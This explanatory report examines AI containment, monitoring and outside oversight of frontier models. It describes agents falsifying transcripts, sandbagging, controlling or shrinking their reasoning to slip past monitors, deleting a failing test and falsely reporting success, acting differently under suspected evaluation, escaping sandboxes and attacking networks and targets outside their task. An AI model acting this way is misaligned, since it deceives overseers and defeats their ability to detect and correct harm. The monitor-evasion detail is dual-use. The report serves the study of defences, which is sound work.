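An agent's transcript consists largely of text the agent produced, whereas the programs and people recorded in ordinary security logs usually cannot write the logs themselves. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that companies should treat transcripts, reasoning and actions as untrusted input, much as a website treats anything a stranger types into a form. The systems that record and display them then need the same protection as other critical security systems.

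Reviewers rarely read raw files, so an accurate record does not help them if a viewing program or automatic summary leaves out part of a session. The monitor is also a language model, so the agent's text can sway its judgement as well as inform it.

Agents falsified transcript entries in the July incident, so the concern is practical. Rein considers current models still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from people, because the recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in reasoning and logs. But people would not know about a well-hidden incident, so the known incidents cannot show how often concealment succeeds.

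Better engineering can reduce this risk. Besides recording commands outside the agent's control, a company can store the records where entries can be added but not changed, and keep a second copy under separate credentials. It can also compare the agent's transcript with network records, because altering the transcript does not change the record of which addresses the agent's machine contacted. These measures depend on agents being unable to break into the logging systems, which becomes harder to guarantee as models get better at hacking.

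### Harm spread over many sessions

A monitor that judges one session at a time can miss a plan spread across several. In AISI's simulated hacking tests, Astra sometimes made legitimate contributions to a software project to build trust before it tried to get malicious code accepted. A monitor that saw only one of these contributions would have had little reason to flag it. Similarly, an agent in the July attack might have done only a small part of the work and passed its results to others.

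Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is even harder to detect. OpenAI told Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, and both reduced their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. The first layer of the company's production monitoring, which did not see the instruction, caught almost none of the sandbagging. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably".

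Statistics across many sessions can sometimes reveal misbehaviour that individual sessions do not. Suppose an agent normally fails 20% of its research tasks but deliberately fails another 5%. Over 100 tasks, chance alone typically moves the failure rate by about 4 percentage points, so a rate of 25% would not stand out. Over 10,000 tasks, chance moves it by only about 0.4 points, so the same increase would be unmistakable. But the company has to know that the agent fails 20% of tasks without sandbagging, and it may have no record of this if the model has sandbagged since its first day.

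Companies can do more of this analysis by linking sessions that share an account, project or memory file, such as the sessions in which Anthropic's test model planted bugs.

### When written reasoning is informative

A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each word, so on a hard problem it usually has to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. A monitor can read this part of the work. That makes some kinds of concealment difficult, but the text may still be incomplete or misleading.

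In 2025, OpenAI researchers tested monitors in three ways. In some tasks, they changed one detail, such as adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could tell that the change had affected the model's answer. In a second set, the monitor had to identify the steps the model took. In a third, it had to predict whether the result had some property, such as being a cheat. Monitors generally did better when the model's chain of thought was longer.

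*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real session in which an agent could not get a software test to work and deleted it. The agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but told the user in its final message that the tests had been converted successfully.

Written reasoning becomes less useful for monitoring when a model no longer needs it. AISI estimates the difficulty of the hardest mathematics problems a model can solve without written working, measured by how long a strong student would need to solve them. Its estimate rose from 3.6 minutes for Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra, though some of the increase may come from Astra having seen similar problems in training. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI's December report gives an estimate of about 40 minutes for Astra and at most six for the earlier models it tested.

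A model may also write a reason that did not drive its answer. When OpenAI's researchers changed the task in one set of health questions, Astra's answers shifted, but in its reasoning Astra justified them on grounds that seemed independent of the change. In coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described its workaround as normal restructuring of code, while Sol more openly described its own as getting round a restriction. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but a monitor can be misled whether or not the model intends to conceal anything.

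The third problem is that some models can control what they write in their chains of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' lack of control as reassuring, because a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request probably cannot disguise it either. Astra has made that finding largely out of date. When asked to think about anything except the question, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its chain of thought and then answered correctly.

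| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics solved without written working, in student time (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Followed an instruction about how to write its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| The same ability, in chains of about 1,000 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Sandbagged answers caught by a monitor that read only the reasoning, when the model was told to hide (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

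The last row is an especially difficult case because a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question shows almost nothing about intent. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on other research that suggests the same weakness, that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

### What monitors can still catch

Most of these results come from tests in which researchers told Astra to misbehave or to hide, so they show what it can do but not how often it would do it. One more troubling result comes from a test in which OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system and, in some runs, added only that a monitor was reading its reasoning. In those runs, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor missed attacks it would otherwise have caught, although nobody had asked Astra to evade it. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions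 caught every successful attack.

Access to both reasoning and actions also helped in other tests. OpenAI gave Astra secret mathematics problems to solve during ordinary programming work, each requiring between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor that had access to the whole session always detected the extra work. The company therefore thinks Astra cannot hide long reasoning inside innocent text, which would mainly limit its undetected misbehaviour to things it can do without writing much. However, the monitor was looking for unrelated mathematics, and a company will not always know what kind of side task to look for.

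Monitoring only a model's actions is less reliable. AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

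After these findings, METR's argument that models would have had to plan an attack on a monitor in writing is weaker for simple plans than it was in June. METR (2026) based it on a three-week exercise at Anthropic, in which a researcher played the part of an AI model and defeated monitors with modest effort. The argument probably still holds for complicated plans, because forty minutes' worth of mathematics is far less work than three weeks of planning, and skill at mathematics may not carry over to sabotage.

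### How training changes the reasoning

Training strengthens whatever behaviour leads to a high score. If a developer penalises a model for writing that it intends to cheat but still rewards answers obtained by cheating, the model can score highest by cheating without writing about it. In OpenAI's March 2025 study of chain-of-thought monitoring, agents trained under such a penalty kept cheating but learned to hide their intentions, which made their reasoning less useful to a monitor.

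Astra's results suggest that developers need to do more than avoid grading the reasoning. The model's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, even though OpenAI is fairly confident that it applied no significant direct pressure to the reasoning text. The company is still investigating why.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two warning signs: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it controls the reasoning it writes. Models could do more without written reasoning when their initial training had made them better at predicting text, and when their architecture was changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Developers use all of these methods to make models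 more capable, so they cannot simply stop using them. The study concludes that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

Neither warning sign measures actual evasion. A model might be able to hide its reasoning but never do so, and OpenAI found Astra more likely than Sol to respect security restrictions. But a company that relies on this is trusting the model's good behaviour, which monitoring is partly meant to check.

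### Does Astra reason outside text?

In early September, press reports said that Astra used a looped Transformer, which does more computation per token by passing information through the same layers several times. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) reported that Astra does more of its thinking beyond human oversight. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

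The test results support part of this account. Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing anything down. But it still writes a chain of thought and has not replaced it with a private language. The test with secret mathematics problems suggests that it needs the text for longer work. AISI found the reasoning compressed and sometimes unclear, but generally understandable.

The architecture's contribution is less certain. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain why Astra controls its reasoning better than earlier models. That statement does not cover Astra's ability to work without written reasoning, an ability that the November study found some architectural changes can improve.

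Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were worried less about Astra than about the precedent it set for other companies. If a future design moved most long reasoning out of text, hiring more people to read transcripts would not let monitors see that reasoning. Companies would need other methods, such as monitoring a model's internal activity, and would have to show that they work. OpenAI has said that it will not let monitoring decline further beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned.

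### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the company will underestimate how often the model misbehaves and may monitor it too lightly. The transcripts used to develop the monitor may also differ from those of real misbehaviour.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether models would falsify data in a simulated research task. Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra in 17 of 10,000. But in 41% to 51% of samples across Apollo's tests, depending on how long Astra could reason, its reasoning included the possibility that it was under evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

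Bad behaviour in a test can be just as hard to interpret. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 samples when the rules did not mention internet access. It often considered that the environment might be fake, and AISI does not yet know whether it would have held back if it had believed the targets were real. Even if it would have, that restraint would be a weak safeguard, because a model can mistake the real internet for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

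Building tests from real work can make them more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks by its employees and had Astra and Sol continue each conversation with simulated tools. Another model tried to tell the simulated sessions from the originals. It picked Astra's version as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol.

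Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of these sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model's reasoning did so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is fairly good evidence that Astra behaves better in ordinary coding work. However, the check misses any awareness that the models did not write down, a problem that grows as models write less of their reasoning.

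Monitoring real work avoids artificial tests, but a model may behave differently when it knows it is being monitored. AISI found that models sometimes do, according to 凤凰网.

### Monitors that share the agent's faults

Companies often use one of their own models to monitor another. The two may have had similar training on much of the same data, so an excuse that leads the agent to misbehave may also lead the monitor to let the misbehaviour pass, even if the monitor is not deliberately helping the agent.

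Wijk and colleagues encountered this problem while investigating the July attack. They relied mainly on Sol to analyse the transcripts, although agents running on Sol had taken a small part in the attack. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as harmless. The model analysing the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had given their approval on the message board. The investigators found no specific evidence that either analysis was intentionally misleading.

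A second monitor adds less protection when it shares the first one's faults. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of harmful sessions. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of harmful sessions get past both. If half of each monitor's misses come from excuses that get past both, and the rest are independent, the figure is about 11%. A company that tested the monitors separately and assumed independence would therefore expect only a little over a third of the failures that would actually occur.

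Using models from different developers should help, though they may share some faults because they learn from similar text. An older model may be less likely to share a new model's faults, but METR found that monitors do worse when the agent is much more capable than they are. Simple rules, such as an alarm for any connection to an unapproved address, do not depend on a model's judgement, but they cover only harms someone thought of in advance.

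A company can also show different monitors different evidence. Monitors usually work better when they can read a model's reasoning, so hiding it from all of them would be a mistake. But Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's offline monitoring, and a second monitor without access to that reasoning would have had a much better chance of catching the attack.

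## Can containment hold against models that find new security flaws?

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the Institute's most secure simulated company network in every run they completed, although nobody had planted a way in.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it, with help from the US security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The network has separate sections for office work, administration and research. Its protections include a special workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that looks for attacks on each machine.

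Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no account on it. AISI told each model to gain administrator control of the research section and gave it no hints.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

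The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. All 12 runs succeeded. The true success rate could still be as low as about 74%, but even that would be very high for an attack that costs $168 to try.

The models also did original security research. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier simulations. Such research matters for containment because fixing every published flaw does not stop an agent that can find an unpublished one.

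Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack would be:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), therefore warns that the results do not reflect public use.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team and no AI system to respond to alarms.
- One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September onwards.
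- A configuration error in a router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

Zorz notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could also have improved the models' results.

### AISI's earlier results in 2026

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control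 system, in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the simulations.

The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say in April whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The Astra results resolve that question for a network with stronger security controls, but not for one with human defenders. AISI has said it plans tests with active defenders.

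Results on real software are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges built on real systems, up from 34 for Sol, but failed the other 62%. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes, however, that Astra has found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems without human help. This ability is directly relevant to sandboxes because containers depend on the operating system's kernel.

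OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, without human help, the model can either develop working zero-day attacks against many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models, and Zero Energy comes close to directly testing the second ability.

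### What the result means for a company's own network

RAND's security levels assume that skilled attackers are scarce and expensive. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, an SL1 attacker's $1,000 budget would pay for 5 runs against Zero Energy, and an SL2 attacker's $10,000 budget would pay for 59. A company that needs to stop only amateurs and ordinary criminals may therefore need stronger defences than RAND's 2024 lists suggest, if such attackers can get a comparable model without safeguards. OpenAI's filters are meant to prevent that, but they would not stop someone who had stolen the weights.

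An agent inside an AI company may also start with more than AISI's models had, such as valid logins, the company's source code and permission to run for days. In July, agents took over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, so the risk is not limited to simulated office networks.

But AISI told its models to attack, so the result does not show how often they would attack unprompted. AISI also did not test whether a model could cross an air gap or copy terabytes of weights past a hardware limit on outgoing data.

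The missing security team is the largest uncertainty. A good team might have noticed the models' experiments and removed the models from the network, but not every team is good. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA sent testers to attack two critical infrastructure organisations, the testers gained extensive control at both, and only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

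Defenders also have to respond quickly. On July 19, more than five and a half hours passed between OpenAI's first alert and when responders began to stop the runs. With the same delay, the fastest attack on Zero Energy would have finished before responders acted, even if it had set off an alarm in its first minute. The median attack, detected equally early, would still have had almost ten hours left to run.

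### When layers fail together

Defence in depth means putting several barriers in an attacker's way, so that no single failure lets the attacker through. Suppose an agent has to get past a sandbox, a network filter and a login check, and each fails once in a hundred attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

Suppose staff manage all three barriers through one administration service, and break-ins to this service cause a tenth of each barrier's failures. Anyone who takes over the service can open all three at once. A takeover happens in 0.1 × 0.01 of attempts, or one in a thousand. The risk of all three failing is then a thousand times higher than if they failed independently, although each barrier still fails only once in a hundred attempts when someone tests it alone.

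| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| Two independent layers | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three independent layers | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three layers that share the service | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Four layers that share the service | About 1 in 1,000 |

A fourth layer adds almost nothing if it depends on the same service as the other three, and two independent layers are safer than four that share a service. A credential that works on every layer creates the same weakness. In July, OpenAI's package service was a shared weakness of this kind. The router error in Zero Energy similarly let the models skip a layer that the designers had counted on.

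The one-in-a-million figure also assumes that an agent starts again from the outside after every failure. An agent that keeps its position after passing each barrier needs about 100 attempts per barrier on average, or 300 for all three. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their footholds, so many of them could start well inside.

Defenders can restore much of the protection by removing an agent before it reaches the next barrier. Suppose an agent succeeds in 1% of its attempts, and defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and removing it after each failure. Its chance of getting past one barrier before being removed is then 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%, and its chance of getting past all three is about 0.5%. If a better model succeeds in 10% of attempts and the defenders do not improve, the chance of getting past all three rises to about 33%.

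### Can defenders keep pace?

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. Running GPT-6.2 Astra against a copy of a company's network every day would cost about $61,000 a year at the Zero Energy median, which is very little for a frontier company. Anthropic already has unreleased models attack its sandboxes so staff can repair them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the NCSC is planning a national system called Cyber Shield, in which "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against attacks.

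Some evidence suggests that this approach works. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that AI is helping software makers find and fix flaws at record rates, and that Linux kernel developers fixed more than a thousand in a single month. By early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks. The NCSC's chief executive still expects one, and attacks may have stayed down partly because few attackers have had access to the strongest models.

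Repairing a flaw is harder to automate than finding one. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that an attacker's software gets a clear signal when an attack works, whereas defensive work often has no clear test of success. Defenders also act on live systems, where a bad update or network rule can cause the disruption they want to prevent. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's conclusion that a person still has to weigh each action and that defence by autonomous agents cannot yet be relied on.

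Chismon's argument is less worrying for an AI company running tests than for a bank or hospital. The NCSC suggests judging an automatic defence by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Pausing one evaluation affects one job, which staff can restart, so a company could let software do this without waiting for a person. Automatically changing the network rules of a training cluster is riskier, because a mistake could halt work on thousands of chips.

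The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by advising organisations to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). An AI company could likewise reduce the number of services that a sandbox can contact inside its own network. This helps even against unknown flaws, because an agent cannot attack a service it cannot reach.

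Testing can also miss flaws, and an agent needs only one. If a sandbox has 20 exploitable flaws and testing has an independent 95% chance of finding each, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

A model also cannot test for attacks beyond its own ability. If AISI had relied on Sol to check Zero Energy, the network would have looked secure, but both Astra models broke in every time. A company therefore needs its newest model to test its containment, but it has to run that model inside containment that only weaker models have tested. It can reduce the risk of the first runs by keeping them short, giving the model little access and having staff ready to stop it.

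### Better-behaved models

Another view is that companies must also make models less likely to attack containment, because it may fail. The chance of an escape is the chance that a model tries multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a new model is ten times as likely to succeed, the risk stays the same only if the model is a tenth as likely to try.

OpenAI describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Past coding tasks support this, as Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags after OpenAI excluded suspected tests. That improvement would not be enough in the example, because 43% as many attempts with ten times the success rate would result in 4.3 times as many escapes. Flags on coding tasks are also only a rough guide to how often a model would try to escape.

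Better model behaviour would prevent some failures that security updates cannot. In most of the summer's breaches, as Martin notes, models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A model that checked whether it was allowed to use a working password would have caused less harm.

A company cannot rely on a model's good behaviour instead of containment, because the model may behave differently outside tests and anyone who steals its weights can remove the safety training.

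### Unreleased models and the case for holding back

Some people at the companies think neither approach is ready for the strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 24 that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. The report's more than two dozen sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

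Some sources thought the technical problems could be solved, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", which would defeat many current safety methods.

Spokespeople for OpenAI and Anthropic responded without denying that the models were hard to contain. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. Anthropic had already delayed the start of training for one recent model to allow more security work.

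The sources are unnamed, and the report does not identify the tests or give failure rates. "Difficult to contain" could mean anything from a few escapes from a deliberately weak sandbox to repeated failures of the company's best one. The claim is still plausible, because OpenAI's released models can defeat a carefully designed network when their safeguards are off, and a much stronger model could well defeat more.

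Using a model only internally keeps it away from customers who might misuse it, but Anthropic is right that this does not solve the problem, because the company still depends on containment.

A company could instead wait to run a model with tools until it had better safeguards. This would prevent even failures that nobody knows how to detect, which testing and monitoring could miss. But the pause may have to begin before training ends, as OpenAI's did in September, because agents already use tools during reinforcement learning.

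Pausing has drawbacks, because staff can study some of a strong model's weaknesses only by running it, and a competitor that does not pause may get ahead. A company also needs to decide what evidence would justify ending the pause, or it may end it because of commercial pressure. For example, it could require that its strongest available models fail to escape the planned environment in a set number of attempts, and that staff stop every simulated escape within an hour. These tests would check specific claims about the new model's containment, but passing them would not prove that the model was safe.

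The evidence supports using all three approaches, with more caution for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. When the improvement is small, developers can learn a lot from tests with the previous model about whether the sandbox will hold. The change from Sol to Astra shows how little they can learn from those tests when the improvement is large, so delay is easier to justify in such cases.

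### Is strong isolation compatible with research?

Agents can do a good deal of research without the internet. They can prove theorems, design experiments and rewrite programs with a fixed set of libraries, and staff can bring in copies of papers and documentation. An air-gapped facility would slow such work but not prevent it.

Isolating agents from the company's own systems is much harder. The Claude agent that found the cause of the crashing training jobs needed access to the cluster to do so. An agent that runs experiments has to start jobs, change code and read results, and it could use the same permissions to sabotage the research. A sealed network might prevent another attack on a company like Hugging Face, but the safety of the work inside would still depend on monitoring, narrow permissions and the model's behaviour.

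For some of this work, companies could keep the strongest model in a closed environment where it only proposes experiments, and have a less capable system run them after a reviewer has checked them. This limits what the strongest model can do directly, but the reviewer might not recognise a harmful proposal, and the model would learn less from experiments it could not adjust as they ran.

Suppose agents double a research team's output and isolation reduces that output by a quarter. The team would still produce 50% more than it would without agents, but a competitor with the same agents and no isolation would produce a third more than this team. A company might therefore reject isolation because it fears falling behind, even though isolated agents would still make it much more productive.

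## Who checks these safeguards, and what do the rules require?

Outsiders need an AI company's permission to test its sandboxes or read its agents' transcripts, and a company that loosens its containment to keep up with competitors has no reason to announce it. Most of what the public knows comes from the companies' own reports, from outsiders they let in, or from victims such as Hugging Face. The law imposes some duties, but few require a company to show that its safeguards work.

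### Risk reports and their reviewers

In a risk report, the company chooses the evidence, makes the argument and decides what to redact. An outside reviewer may see more than the public does. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

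METR found that this section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then prepared changes, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, so readers can see what the criticism changed.

Jurkovic and colleagues had less access in October, when they reviewed part of Anthropic's August report using only the company's internal version of it. Reviewers who see only a report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't check its evidence against the company's records. The review was also done under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto it or redact any part of it, though Anthropic did neither.

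A veto makes published reviews less informative even if a company seldom uses it. Suppose outsiders write ten reviews, three of them unfavourable, and companies block two of those three. The public then sees eight reviews, only one of them unfavourable, and cannot know that two were blocked.

METR removed the companies' veto over publication when it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. It still sent them a draft of its report a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits after their comments. But METR acknowledges that it did not design this pilot "to provide robust accountability". A company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and withdrew.

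The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR needs good relations with the companies to get access, and it admits that this affected how hard it resisted redactions. It also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stands by its conclusions, but wants future assessments to have clearer rules on what companies must disclose.

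### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, with broad access, The Decoder reported. Wijk and colleagues carried out a much narrower investigation between late July and mid-August. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which limited them to events between June 26 and July 13. Nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from July 7 or later.

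That left out the May message board, the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's internal investigation and its planned fixes. The best-known outside investigation of a containment failure therefore did not check whether the new containment and monitoring are effective. The investigators also could not run experiments on the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away. They gave OpenAI more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 word for word.

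Critics argued that the team was too small and the scope too narrow to explain why the agents behaved as they did. Some objected to calling the report independent when OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite the investigators next time.

The investigators reply that finding root causes was never part of their assignment. They took no payment but accepted free computing credits. OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. They consider the exercise an excellent precedent. They also acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and say this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions but not their main conclusions.

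The reply is persuasive about what the agents did, since the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. But it does not answer the criticism about causes, because no independent party has examined the research model's training.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testing a model also reveals little about whether the company monitors all uses of the model or how staff respond to an alarm. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can, in principle, examine earlier stages of development, monitoring coverage and staff responses.

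Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that METR staff had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require some redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

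METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic is an example of how such terms can work in practice. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their time there came to roughly 140 working days, compared with 18 for the three investigators at OpenAI.

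Anthropic made heavy redactions to remove information that, it said, could help other developers move faster, but METR could still share its main conclusions about risk freely. METR also had the right to reveal that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. This improves on silent redaction because readers can see how much they are taking on trust.

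OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control of them or their successors. The team will also examine whether a monitor could detect the reasoning involved. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

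| Outside check | What the outsiders can see | Time | What the company can do to the published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic's August report | The internal version of the report | A fairly light review | Veto or redact it |
| METR on four companies | The best internal models, their full reasoning, and information about monitoring | Four-week assessment window | Redact its own information, or leave before approving any of it |
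| Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board | Six days on site | Redact non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews with staff | 11 weeks | Redact non-public information, which METR may disclose |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training, tests and internal use, within agreed limits | Four months | Redact confidential information and ask for delays, though Apollo may explain its limits |
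| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal alignment tests | Six weeks | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

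OpenAI responded that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and can use a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the partners credible and welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

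Access to staff and their messages matters particularly for containment. An evaluator who could read only model transcripts would probably never have learned of the June 27 decision to let OpenAI's test continue.

Giving evaluators more access also doesn't settle what they should check. Cotra was one of the three investigators at OpenAI, but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity. She warns that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and there are no settled methods for measuring it. She has a strong case on alignment, but containment and monitoring are easier to check. An evaluator can try to reach the internet from a sandbox, insert synthetic attacks into live traffic, or time how long staff take to stop a run. The published plans of Apollo and Transluce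 mostly concern how models behave, so their work is unlikely to show whether OpenAI's networks would contain a model.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is the broadest binding law. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test those models, reduce serious risks from developing and using them, report serious incidents without undue delay, and maintain "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. These duties began in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

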